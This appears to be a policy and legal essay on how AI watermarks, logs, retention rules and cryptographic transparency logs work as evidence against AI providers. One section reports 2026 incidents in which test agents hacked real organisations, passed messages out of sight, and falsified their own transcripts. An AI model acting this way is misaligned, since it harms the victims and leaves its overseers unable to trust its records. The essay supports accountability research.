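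Signatories to the Code must keep their detectors working on old content. If a signatory replaces a detector, the new version must still recognise earlier marks. If it closes a detector without replacing it, it must give the tool to the regulators, who could then test old files. The Code doesn't require regulators to run these tests for a private claimant.

Logging and fingerprinting are optional under the Code. A signatory that uses them to identify its own content must limit them to outputs, give users control over what it stores, and delete the logs once they have served their purpose. The Code states that this creates no general commitment to keep prompts. An output-only log could show that a chatbot named a dangerous dose, but not what the user had asked.

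The Code requires signatories to keep some records about themselves. They must measure their detectors' error rates on content of different lengths and subjects, before launch and regularly afterwards. They must also document how they comply and give regulators that documentation on a reasoned request. They don't have to publish the results. Anthropic has not published its detector's error rates, but it should now have them on file, and an American plaintiff could ask for them in discovery.

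### What the AI Office can demand

The July amendments made the AI Office, part of the European Commission, the only regulator under the Act for most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Office also has sole authority over AI built into the largest online platforms, including Grok on X. It can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy its records and demand explanations of how its systems work.

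It can also order a company to keep any data and documents needed to assess whether it is complying with the Act. This is the nearest equivalent in the AI Act to the preservation order in the ChatGPT copyright case. Anyone can complain to the Office, and the provision doesn't require a formal investigation before such an order is issued. But because the material has to relate to a duty under the Act, a family whose child died after talking to a chatbot would have to connect the chats to one of those duties, and Article 50 on marking would be little help.

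The Office would also have to act quickly, because OpenAI normally deletes its API monitoring logs within 30 days. When a national regulator asks the Office to look into a company, it has up to four months to say whether it will, and it has five years to punish an infringement. A national regulator that wants the logs should therefore ask for a retention order in its first letter.

A private claimant may never see the information the Office collects, because the amended Act allows it to be used only for the purposes of the Act. Even the Commission's staff need the company's agreement to use that information in a case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's platform law. The Office must publish the main content of any decision against a company, and a claimant could at least learn from it which records to ask for.

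Another part of the amendments gives companies a reason to keep records without requiring them to. Since December 2, the Act has banned systems that foreseeably and reproducibly generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. According to the amending regulation, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the risk. A company with no record of blocked requests, complaints or repairs would struggle to show that its safeguards do this. Never having flagged the danger may help a provider in a negligence case, but it could count against the provider under this ban.

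### Logs for high-risk systems

The AI Act's logging rule applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, and not to ordinary chatbots.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to automatically record events relevant to spotting risks and monitoring how the system works (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). It doesn't require a copy of every input and output. It lists minimum contents only for certain biometric systems, whose logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result.

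Providers must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 19, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* sets out. The European Commission's *Article 26* gives the same minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the systems. Each duty covers only logs under the organisation's own control. A regulator can demand a provider's logs if it gives reasons, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 21 AI Act Cooperation with competent authorities*, but that article gives no such right to the person the system judged.

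Suppose an employer's software rejects a job applicant in January, and in September she learns that it rejected most women. The employer and the software's provider could both lawfully have deleted the log in July. A surviving log may contain her score but not show whether a recruiter looked at her application. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that typical logs are inadequate because they omit this kind of information, and many serious failures arise from how people delegate to a system and oversee it. This criticism seems right for a claim about careless supervision. For a claim that the software was biased, scores and inputs from many applicants would be more useful.

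None of this is in force yet. For the uses the Act lists, such as hiring, the amendments moved the start from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they moved it from August 2, 2027 to August 2, 2028. A system already on the market by the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030. Unchanged hiring software could therefore run for years without the logs the Act will require of new systems.

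Under Article 25, a company that puts a general-purpose AI system to a high-risk use can itself become the provider, with the provider's duty to keep logs. This can happen to an employer that uses a general chatbot to rank job applicants, but the most detailed logs may be on OpenAI's or Anthropic's servers, outside the employer's control.

### California's detection tool

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, was due to take effect on January 1, 2026, but a second law, AB 853, postponed it to August 2. It applies to companies whose generative systems have more than a million monthly users and are publicly accessible in the state, but it doesn't cover text. These companies must offer the public a free detection tool for images, video and audio, as Luan and colleagues note.

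Its hidden mark has to contain more than the EU's. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the mark must provide the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link. The identifier could be used to find an entry in the company's generation log, but the law doesn't require the company to keep that log, so the entry may not exist.

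The tool must report what it finds about the system but withhold anything that could identify the user. The company can't collect personal information from people who use the tool, except contact details from those who agree to give feedback. It also can't keep their files longer than necessary. These limits protect a victim who uploads an intimate picture, and they do little to hinder a plaintiff, who already has the file.

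The state's attorney general and local government lawyers can seek $5,000 for each violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. Victims can't sue under the Act, but they can use the tool's result as evidence in another case. From January 1, 2027, AB 853 will also bar large online platforms, as far as is technically feasible, from knowingly stripping provenance data or signatures. If the ban works, the restaurant's owner would be more likely to find a manifest on the posted picture.

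### China and India

China's labelling measures took effect on September 1, 2025. They require visible labels on many kinds of AI content, including text. Files must also carry hidden metadata containing the provider's name or code and a reference number for the content. A provider may supply a version without the visible label if a user asks for it and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep logs, including who received the content, for at least six months.

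Such a log would help the authorities find a user who passed off a fake as real. It would be less useful against the provider, since it doesn't have to show what the company knew or whether its safeguards worked. Besides this six-month rule, separate Chinese rules on synthetic media, in force since 2023, require providers to keep logs as other laws direct.

India's amended rules for online intermediaries took effect on February 20, 2026. A service that lets people create realistic synthetic audio or visuals must label them and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. The identifier points to the service's system rather than to the user. The definition of synthetic content does not cover text. Whether a chatbot company counts as an intermediary is debatable, because it produces the content itself.

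India's older rules add a preservation duty that the other laws lack. An intermediary that removes unlawful material or acts on a complaint about it must keep the material and associated records for investigators for 180 days, or longer if a court or authorised agency requires it. This is sensible because the complaint itself triggers the duty, but it doesn't help if nobody complains until after the records would ordinarily have been deleted.

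| Law | Who must comply | What they must mark or record | Required retention | Who can use it | What it is evidence of |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2), from August 2, 2026 | Providers of generative systems | Audio, images, video and text | None for conversations | Under the Code, the public; approved experts for plain text | The content, and its provider if the provider follows the Code |
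| EU, Articles 12, 19 and 26, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Event logs | At least 6 months | Regulators | How the system operated |
| California, from August 2, 2026 | Providers with over 1 million monthly users | Images, video and audio | None for conversations | Anyone, through the free tool | The content, its provider and its date |
| China, from September 1, 2025 | Generative services and online platforms | Text, images, audio and video | At least 6 months when a user gets unlabelled content | Mainly regulators | The content, its provider and the recipient |
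| India, from February 20, 2026 | Online intermediaries | Realistic audio and visuals | 180 days for removed material | Courts and authorised agencies | The content and the service that made it |

### The duty to delete

Privacy law, by contrast, restricts logging and retention. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may use only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and may keep it only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). People can also ask a company to erase their data, and the company normally has a month to respond.

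A provider that can't produce a chat may argue that the GDPR required it to delete the chat. This is often a good argument if the user asked for erasure. It is weaker if the chat was deleted automatically, because the GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period and providers have chosen very different ones. A provider may still have good privacy reasons for choosing a period such as 30 days.

Despite the right to erasure, a company can keep data that it needs for a legal claim or that EU or national law requires it to keep. The exception for legal claims doesn't oblige a company to keep anything, so a provider expecting a lawsuit could try to use it to save the chats that help its defence and let the rest expire, unless a court or some other rule makes it keep the rest too. The exception also doesn't justify storing everybody's chats forever because someone might sue one day.

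An order from the AI Office or a European court would create a legal duty to keep the data. An American order creates a duty under foreign law, which doesn't count as a legal obligation under the GDPR. OpenAI would therefore have needed another justification, such as the exception for legal claims, to keep European users' deleted chats under the New York court's preservation order. Sending those chats to the United States would also have to comply with the GDPR's rules on transfers.

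For high-risk systems, the AI Act is meant to settle the conflict between log retention and data protection in advance. Companies must keep logs for at least six months unless data-protection law provides otherwise. The German data-protection site datenschutz notizen calls this minimum a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A company that wants to keep personal data for two years would still have to justify the extra eighteen months.

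Article 15 of the GDPR can also help users get evidence, because it lets people obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's highest court held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data. By the same reasoning, a reviewer's note about a user's chats is probably that user's personal data, and a risk score on the account might be too. A European user may therefore be able to get records that an American would have to sue for, although the company can withhold some material to protect trade secrets or other people.

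Article 18 of the GDPR lets users who need their data for a legal claim ask a company to keep it after the company no longer needs it. Someone considering a claim should make that request before deleting anything. The GDPR doesn't cover dead people's data, so the parents of a teenager who has died would have to rely on national law to get the data and have it preserved.

### Disputes that fall between the laws

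These laws do little to help the user who took a dangerous dose of medicine. California's and India's rules don't cover text. The watermark required by the EU could help show that a long answer came from the provider's model, but a short answer might have no mark, and the record of the user's question could be gone in either case. The user could request the chat under the GDPR if the provider still had it. The EU's new product liability rules let a court order the defendant to disclose evidence, but only evidence it has.

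In cases about suicide or violence, families usually have to prove what the company knew, but none of the marking rules requires a company to create a safety flag, keep it or record who read it. A watermark on every message that Adam Raine received would have added almost nothing to his parents' case, because they already had the chats and OpenAI wasn't denying that ChatGPT wrote them.

Marking helps more with fake sexual images, because the victim often has the image but doesn't know which system made it. The laws leave a gap for apps built on another company's model, as in the Tennessee teenagers' case. In the EU, the app's provider must ensure that its images are marked, but the Code only encourages the model's developer to build the watermark into the model. California's law wouldn't directly cover an app with fewer than a million users, but a larger provider that licenses its system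 must require the app company to preserve the system's ability to add the hidden mark. The provider must revoke the licence if it learns that the app company has removed that ability. The maker of an app built on freely downloadable weights might ignore the rules altogether.

None of these laws would give the news publishers the fair sample of ChatGPT's conversations that they need. A watermark on each copied passage would identify only the examples that someone had already found. The logging rules for high-risk systems wouldn't help either, because they won't apply to ordinary chatbots when they take effect.

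## The conflict of interest when a provider vouches for itself

Even where the law requires a mark or a log, the provider makes most of the decisions that determine what the record can prove. Nobody outside the provider has to approve these decisions, and it could make each one in its own favour while giving a respectable reason.

| Decision | What a self-interested provider might do | Trace it would leave |
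|---|---|---|
| Whether to mark content | Leave the mark off products that attract complaints | Dated lists of marked models; results of outside tests |
| What to log | Store a risk score but not the reviewer's reasons | Design documents; empty fields |
| When to delete | Shorten the retention period after learning of a danger | Old versions of the policy; emails about the change |
| Where to set the detector's threshold | Set it so high that few of its harmful outputs test positive | Calibration tests; scores just below the threshold |
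| Who may query the detector | Admit researchers and turn away claimants | Applications and refusals |
| Who settles a disputed result | Repeat its own test and uphold the result | Complaints and replies, if it keeps them |

Most of these traces are in the provider's own files. Outsiders can save copies of public policies and lists, and Desyatirikov used such copies to show roughly when Anthropic began marking Sonnet 5's text. Outsiders would normally need legal discovery or a regulator's help to get the rest.

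The detection threshold is probably the easiest choice for a provider to skew unnoticed. In the independent tests of SynthID-Text, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% of unmarked prose found 39% of the marked passages. If the scores for marked and unmarked text follow bell curves of equal width, a provider that cut false alarms to 0.1% would find only about 15%. It could truthfully say it wanted to protect students from false accusations, but about three in five of the harmful passages it used to catch would now be reported as "not detected".

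Timing is often the best clue to motive. A company that has deleted chats after 30 days ever since its launch probably didn't choose that period with a particular lawsuit in mind. But if another company received an internal warning and a week later cut its retention period from two years to 30 days, a judge would want to know why.

### Claims that outsiders can and can't test

Anthropic's announcement of its text watermark in August 2026 started a public argument in which neither side had much evidence. Some users said the watermark ruined Claude's code or secretly identified them, and Anthropic said it did neither. In September, Nemecek and colleagues sorted these claims, along with older ones from Google and OpenAI, by what it would take to settle each one.

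Anyone can test some of a provider's assurances. For example, Anthropic said that the watermark adds no hidden characters, and people who inspected the text character by character found results consistent with that.

Outsiders need the provider's help to check other claims. Testing whether the watermark makes Claude's writing worse would require comparing marked and unmarked answers from the same model, but users can't switch the mark off. The researchers made the comparison on two open models and found no measurable harm to prose. They caution that their results for a published method are not evidence about a company's version of it. A provider might, for example, turn the watermark off wherever the next word is nearly certain, as it often is in code. No provider discloses whether it does this, so the mark could be missing from a large share of a provider's output without outsiders knowing.

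No experiment on the outputs can settle the remaining claims, chiefly Anthropic's assurance that the watermark carries no identifying information. Separate keys for each customer would let the provider trace a text. To rule them out, someone would have to examine how many keys exist, who holds them and how the provider assigns them. Outside tests like Desyatirikov's might find hints of separate keys, but finding none would not prove that there was only one.

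Neither the provider nor its critics can prove whether it uses separate keys, so even an honest provider can't clear itself. Its assurance that it doesn't use them also matters to people with a complaint against it, because a company that did use them could falsely tell a court that it had no way to link a harmful text to an account.

Nemecek and colleagues propose five requirements:

1. Providers should release matched marked and unmarked outputs, and a detector that reports its score and the threshold for a verdict.
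2. They should disclose how they have configured the watermark, including any point at which it switches off and how much output that affects.
3. Accredited auditors should examine how providers manage their keys. Detectors should come with published error rates and a way to dispute a result that doesn't run through the provider alone.
4. Everyone should test watermarks under one protocol, with results broken down by language and type of content.
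5. Providers should offer a common interface, so that someone can submit a text once and get a score from each company's detector.

A provider could meet the first two by itself. The researchers argue that this would be easy, since making matched outputs takes little more than changing a setting, and that the absence of this evidence therefore "reflects a decision rather than a limitation". That seems right about matched outputs and configuration, but it is less clear for scores, because anyone who can query a detector repeatedly can adjust a text until it passes. This gives a provider a security reason to keep scores from the public, though not from an auditor or a court's expert.

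The third category is also less hopeless in a lawsuit than the sorting implies. No accredited auditor of watermark keys exists yet, but an American judge can order a defendant to let an expert inspect its key records under a protective order. The findings might stay confidential, however, and the next claimant would then have to start again.

### Why a provider might prefer a weak watermark

A year earlier, the same research group had blamed incentives more than technology for making companies' watermarks hard to check (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025, *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*). A company gets good publicity from announcing a watermark, whether or not anyone can verify it. A watermark that outsiders can check is more expensive and riskier, because a public detector helps forgers and a restricted one needs secure systems for keys and access. The first company to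 mark its output may lose users to rivals that don't. A company may also hesitate to build something the law might soon stop asking for, since policy can change, as it did in 2025 when the United States revoked the executive order that had promoted watermarking.

OpenAI's history fits the point about rivals. In 2024 it explained why it had not released a text watermark it had built for ChatGPT. According to Nemecek and colleagues, it said that people could remove the mark, that even a low error rate would produce many false accusations at ChatGPT's scale, and that detection might do the most harm to people who rely on AI because English isn't their first language. In August 2024, the Wall Street Journal reported on a survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if OpenAI added a watermark and a rival did not.

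OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding its text watermark were plausible, since translation still defeats text watermarks and false accusations do real damage. But since October 2026 OpenAI has marked ChatGPT's text in the EU, where the law now requires its rivals to do the same. Its new method, textGrain, may be better than the one it shelved, so the law may not fully explain the change. Still, if OpenAI had withheld the watermark only for its users' sake, it must have since decided that the problems are tolerable in Europe.

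The fear of losing users had some basis too. After Anthropic's announcement, the business press reported that people were cancelling their subscriptions. Within a week, a tool meant to remove the watermark collected more than ten thousand endorsements on GitHub, although nobody had shown that it worked. Nemecek and colleagues argue that users reacted this way because they had nothing they could check. If they are right, a provider that allowed outside testing might lose fewer customers, so it would have a selfish reason to be open.

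The EU's rule has reduced the first-mover problem, at least in Europe. It has done less to change the other incentives, because a provider can satisfy the rule with a mark that only its own detector can read well.

### What the 2026 hacking incidents revealed

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies learned that their agents (models that carry out long tasks with software tools) had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests. Most of what the public knows about the break-ins comes from the companies' own transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning. The disclosures are a good test of self-reporting because the records were embarrassing and the companies could have withheld much of what they contained.

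Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, announced on July 16 that it had detected an intrusion. It reconstructed more than 17,000 events from its records but couldn't tell whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI had the records that identified it. On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to find out whether the attack had affected its data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Three days later, OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible, and it disclosed this publicly the next day.

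OpenAI had received earlier warnings. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that in late May one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on July 5 did not know about the board or grasp its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool also raised an alert on June 27, and on-call staff decided that they didn't need to stop the test. A plaintiff would argue that these warnings gave OpenAI notice. OpenAI published this information anyway, which counts in its favour, though Hugging Face had already publicly disclosed the attack.

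OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its findings. It also let in three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) discloses the terms. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment, apart from free use of its models worth about $400,000. OpenAI chose the dates they could study, supplied the data and could remove non-public information from their report. They did not examine how OpenAI ran its own investigation or check the claims in OpenAI's report.

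METR says that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. It also admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of its judgement calls in drafting and editing, though it stands by its conclusions. An investigator who needs the company's permission to return can hardly avoid that worry.

The researchers first thought that PHASEONE, a name that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage of a project. They didn't learn that it was an agent until their third visit, when OpenAI gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, but a small part of the relevant activity was still missing.

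Some agents had worked out how to make their transcripts show one command when they had run another, and METR found small falsifications of this kind in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. So a provider could hand over its complete logs in good faith and still give a court a false account of what its system did.

Outsiders later found things that the companies' reports had left out. *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (Kobie, 2026) describes a Reuters report in which six independent investigators identified ten more websites that OpenAI's agents had used to pass messages. The investigators could find these websites because the agents had left their messages on other people's sites. A week later, OpenAI disclosed six further incidents and a new process for reporting safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety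 incidents*).

A provider can hold evidence against itself for months without examining it. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude had entered the real systems of three organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The earliest dated from April. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so it could have found the earlier ones months sooner if it had looked. The two organisations it had managed to reach by July 30 had noticed nothing.

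Anthropic reported that one of its models had recognised that a target was real and carried on attacking it, though the company could probably have stayed silent for a while. The two organisations could check parts of this account against their own systems, and a public software library should have a record of the malicious package that Claude uploaded there, because the library's security system removed the package. But nobody outside Anthropic could confirm that the other 141,000 runs were clean. Anthropic said it was discussing a review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

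Google took longer to disclose its incidents publicly. The security firm Irregular, which had also run the tests in Anthropic's three incidents, told the companies concerned about the problem in late July. Sabin's *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (2026) reports that Google confirmed on September 18 that Gemini had broken into three companies' systems in May, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google had not thought the incidents required public disclosure. Google did notify the three companies, which had the most urgent need to know, but TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) notes that it has not named them or said which version of Gemini was involved. Irregular has confirmed that the incidents happened, but the public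 has only Google's word that Gemini stopped once it realised the targets were real and that it did no damage.

A fuller outside review would need much more access than any of these companies has publicly given. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

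### When it pays to keep a log

A provider that cares only about money will keep a set of logs if their value to the business, including as a defence in court, exceeds the cost of storing them plus the liability they are likely to create.

Suppose a provider can delete its logs of a batch of flagged conversations now or keep them for another year. Keeping them would be worth $40,000 for improving the company's classifiers and $60,000 for defending lawsuits, and storage would cost $10,000. There is also a 1% chance of a lawsuit in which the logs would add $20 million to what the company has to pay, an expected liability of $200,000. Keeping the logs would leave the provider an expected $110,000 worse off, so it deletes them.

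These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how large a penalty for missing records would have to be. The provider will keep the logs once the expected cost of deleting them exceeds $110,000.

| What happens if the logs are missing | Expected cost of deleting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | Delete |
| In half of such lawsuits, the court assumes the worst and awards the extra $20 million | $100,000 | Delete |
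| The court does so in every such lawsuit | $200,000 | Keep |
| A regulator inspects one provider in ten and fines it $1.5 million for missing logs | $150,000 | Keep |

A court would have to assume the worst in more than 55% of these cases to change the provider's mind. The much smaller fine works because it doesn't depend on anyone suing.

American courts punish the destruction of evidence, sometimes by deciding the case against the party that destroyed it, but Rule 37(e) covers only records that a company already had a duty to preserve. If a log expires on schedule before anyone expects a lawsuit, the provider usually faces no sanction under that rule. The threat of sanctions therefore gives providers a strong reason to keep logs after a complaint arrives, but only a weak one before that.

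If the logs were worth more than $170,000 to the provider as a defence, instead of $60,000, it would keep them even without a penalty. A value that high is quite plausible, since OpenAI has already used stored conversations to defend itself against both the Raines and the news publishers. A provider that deletes everything gives up this kind of evidence, and it often can't tell in advance which chats will help it.

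Actual retention policies also look less cynical than the example. Anthropic keeps flagged consumer chats for up to two years, even though these are the ones most likely to embarrass it in court. Either it thinks their usefulness outweighs the legal risk, or it doesn't decide what to keep by weighing the two.

Staff and competitors also limit what a company can hide. To maintain a false statement about a detector or a deletion policy, a company would probably need many engineers to stay silent, and any of them might resign, talk to a reporter or have to testify. OpenAI's internal debate about the Tumbler Ridge attacker and Google's hacking incidents both became public through the press. Anthropic urged other companies to search their own transcripts, which made it harder for them to say that they had never thought of looking. These pressures discourage lies about things that people inside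 the company know. They do much less when a company never measures its detector's error rate, because employees then have no figure to leak.

Deletion also protects users, and a provider that considers only its own interests will undervalue that protection. A hacker could steal any stored chat, or a stranger's lawyer could demand it. A penalty large enough to make providers keep all their logs would preserve millions of conversations about illnesses and divorces that no court will ever need. It would be better to penalise providers for failing to keep records of their own decisions, such as threshold settings, changes to the retention policy and reviewers' reasons for closing a case. These records contain little private information once users' names are removed, and they are often the ones that would show whether the provider had skewed a decision in its own favour.

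## Records that a provider cannot quietly change

Requiring providers to keep records of threshold settings, retention changes and reviewers' reasons would achieve little if they could rewrite those records after a complaint. Cryptography can make such edits detectable, though it can't prevent them, if the provider has already published a commitment to the record. A commitment is a short value that fixes a record's contents without revealing them.

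### Reducing 20 million logs to 32 bytes

To make such a commitment, the provider first hashes each log. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a log of any length into a 32-byte hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second log with the same hash. The provider then combines the hashes into one value that it can publish.

The simplest method is a chain. The provider computes each log's hash from that log and the previous hash, so the last hash depends on every log. But to prove that a particular log was in a chain of 20 million, the provider would have to supply a hash for every later log, an average of about 10 million hashes, or 320 megabytes.

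A Merkle tree makes the proof much shorter. Suppose a provider has four chats, and in the third its chatbot named a dangerous dose of medicine. The provider hashes the four chats to get A, B, C and D. It then hashes A and B together to get AB, C and D together to get CD, and AB and CD together to get the root. It publishes the root with a time-stamp from an outside authority.

A year later, the user sues and the provider hands over the third chat, along with D and AB. The user's expert hashes the chat to get C, combines it with D to get CD, combines that with AB, and compares the result with the published root. If anyone has changed even one character of the chat, the values won't match. The expert doesn't need to see the other three chats.

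Each extra level doubles the number of logs a tree can hold. A tree with 24 levels holds about 16.8 million, so 20 million logs need 25 levels. The proof for any one log then takes at most 25 hashes, or 800 bytes. For ten billion logs, it would take 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes.

### What a root would expose

If OpenAI had published a root for its original sample of 20 million ChatGPT logs, the news publishers could have identified every log it later replaced. They would also have needed the list of 20 million hashes, to check that the list produced the root and then compare each log with the hash in its position.

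| What the provider does after publishing the root | What a checker finds |
|---|---|
| Deletes a log | A hash with no log to match it |
| Substitutes another log | A log that doesn't match the hash in its position |
| Adds a log that helps its case | A log with no place in the tree |
| Changes a date, risk score or reviewer's note | A mismatch, if the hash covered that field |
| Decompresses an old log from storage | A match, so the log is unaltered |

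A mismatch doesn't show why a log changed. A processing error, OpenAI's explanation for some of its replacements, would look the same as a deliberate swap.

The provider also has to publish the root before it has a reason to alter anything. If it publishes one every midnight, it can edit that day's logs until then. Redaction also makes a log fail the test, because removing a name changes the hash. Almost every log in OpenAI's heavily redacted first production would have failed. One solution is to hash each sentence or field separately and build the log's hash from those. The provider can then withhold a sentence and supply its hash instead, and the rest of the log can still be checked.

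A commitment could also help show that a sample of logs was fair. The provider would first commit to its whole collection, and the judge would then supply a random number that determined which logs to sample. The provider couldn't predict the number, so it couldn't arrange for unfavorable logs to fall outside the sample, although it could delete them before committing.

### The precedent from website certificates

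Browsers already use logs of this kind to check websites, whose certificates are much like those behind signed manifests. If a certification authority mistakenly issues a certificate for a bank's address to a criminal, the criminal can impersonate the bank. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, describes public logs meant to make such mistakes visible.

An authority submits each new certificate to a log, which returns a signed time-stamp committing it to add the certificate to a Merkle tree within a fixed period. The log regularly signs and publishes the tree's root, and it can prove that each new tree contains the previous one unchanged. For a new tree with 20 million entries, that proof contains at most 26 hashes. If the log fails to add a certificate in time or rewrites its history, anyone who detects this has evidence signed by the log.

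Laurie and colleagues leave the search for bad certificates to monitors rather than the logs. A bank, for example, can check every new entry for its own address and recognize a bad certificate because it knows which ones it ordered. Its check would miss a certificate that isn't in a log, but the designers intended browsers to reject those, and Chrome and Safari now generally do. An authority therefore usually has to log its certificates for them to work in those browsers.

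Chatbots lack both of these checks. Users can recognise only their own conversations, and nobody outside the company knows how many there were in total. A chatbot's answer is also just as usable without a log entry. A provider could give each user a signed receipt for every reply, and the user's software could warn them when one was missing. This would protect people who kept their receipts, but the provider usually writes the software and could leave out the warning.

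A dishonest log can also show different trees to different people. A provider might send one root to a regulator and another to a plaintiff, each with valid proofs. Laurie and colleagues say that monitors can detect this by comparing the roots they have received, a practice engineers call gossip. They don't define a way to do it, and they advise treating each log as a trusted third party in the meantime. A provider would find it harder to maintain two versions if it had to send every root to several independent custodians.

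In June 2026, the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, published a general version of the design. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes how an organisation can register any signed statement with a "transparency service" and get a receipt. Birkholz and colleagues had software components in mind, but an AI provider could register its threshold settings or retention policy in the same way. Microsoft documents its own service of this kind and says that registration "prevents deletion or retroactive modification". That slightly overstates the protection, because the cryptography alone only makes such changes detectable.

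### Requests that never reach the log

A commitment proves nothing about an entry the provider never made or one that was false from the start. Birkholz and colleagues note that registering a statement "only proves it was produced by an Issuer", and that an issuer can register some of its statements and withhold others.

These limits are serious in the disputes that matter most here. If xAI had committed to a log of requests Grok refused, the log would have shown that Grok refused some requests, but not that xAI had logged the rest.

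Kamimura (2026), in *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT*, cites the Grok episode as the reason for a stricter kind of log. Before any safety check begins, the system would record an ATTEMPT with a hash of the prompt. It would then record exactly one outcome for that attempt: GENERATE if it produced the content, DENY if it refused, or ERROR if something broke. Each entry would go to a transparency service. The totals must then balance:

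attempts = generated + refused + errors

Suppose an image service logs 1,000 attempts, which produced 700 images, 280 refusals and 20 errors. If it later removes the record of one illegal image, an auditor will notice that the 1,000 attempts have only 999 outcomes, although an attempt may also lack an outcome because the system is still working on it. The provider could hide the image more effectively in other ways.

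| What the provider does | Do the totals reveal it? | Does the published root reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Removes the outcome after registering it | Yes | Yes |
| Removes the attempt and its outcome after registering them | No | Yes |
| Never logs the request | No | No |
| Delivers the image but logs a refusal | No | No |

The rule requiring exactly one outcome per request adds less than it seems to, because the published root already exposes removals. Neither the root nor the rule exposes a request that bypassed the log or a false outcome. The rule does help when a system logs a request and then fails to record the outcome, because the gap is visible at once. Kamimura acknowledges most of these limits. In the latest version of the proposal, dated October 24, 2026, Kamimura no longer claims that logging each attempt first "prevents" selective logging, only that it makes some of it detectable.

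The proposal is an individual Internet-Draft, which anyone can submit to the IETF. No working group has adopted it, it has no consensus behind it, and it expires in April 2027 unless someone renews it. Kamimura belongs to the VeritasChain Standards Organization, whose name may suggest more authority than the draft has. The organisation has published demonstration software but has not assessed it against the draft, and Kamimura knows of no implementation by anyone else. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted these records in a proceeding. Another Internet-Draft on the IETF's site, written for Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, is meant to provide "cryptographic proof that an AI system generated specific content". It relies on the same architecture, so it could prove only that a company signed a statement that an AI system generated the content.

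Evidence from outside the log could reveal some missing entries. An investigator could send the service ordinary requests, keep the replies and later demand the matching entries. If the provider leaves out 1% of requests at random, 300 test requests have a 95% chance of including at least one missing entry. A provider that leaves out only its worst outputs would be much harder to catch, because the investigator would first have to get the service to produce some. Billing records could also help, since a provider that charged for 1,000 images and logged 950 would have to explain the other 50.

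Signed manifests offer another way to check a provider's log. Kamimura's log can include a hash of each generated file, so that someone can match it to the manifest on an image. If a victim found an intact image with xAI's signature and xAI's log had no entry for it, the signature would prove that the log was incomplete. This check would work only if xAI signed its images and logged their hashes. Kamimura makes the hash optional, but it should be compulsory, because otherwise a provider could claim that an entry without a hash was the one for that image.

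### Deleting a chat but keeping its hash

A permanent log can be compatible with a user's right to have a chat erased, because the tree needs only the chat's hash. The provider can delete the text and keep the hash, and every other log's proof will still work. Birkholz and colleagues allow for this by letting an organisation sign a hash in place of a sensitive document, and by letting the transparency service store only hashes.

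A plain hash can still reveal a short message. Someone who suspects that a user typed "am I pregnant?" can hash those words and look for a match. Kamimura's draft uses plain hashes of prompts and relies on access controls, query limits and limited retention to reduce this risk. A better defence is to add a long random number, called a salt, to each chat before hashing it. Guessing the words is useless without the salt, so the provider can delete the text and the salt together, leaving a hash that nobody can connect to the chat. Another method, crypto-shredding, is to encrypt each chat with its own key and destroy that key, which also makes any forgotten backup copies unreadable.

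Whether European privacy law would treat the leftover hash as personal data probably depends on what else the provider keeps. While it has the salt or a table that links the hash to an account, it can still connect the hash to a person. Once it has deleted both, it is much harder to argue that the hash is personal data.

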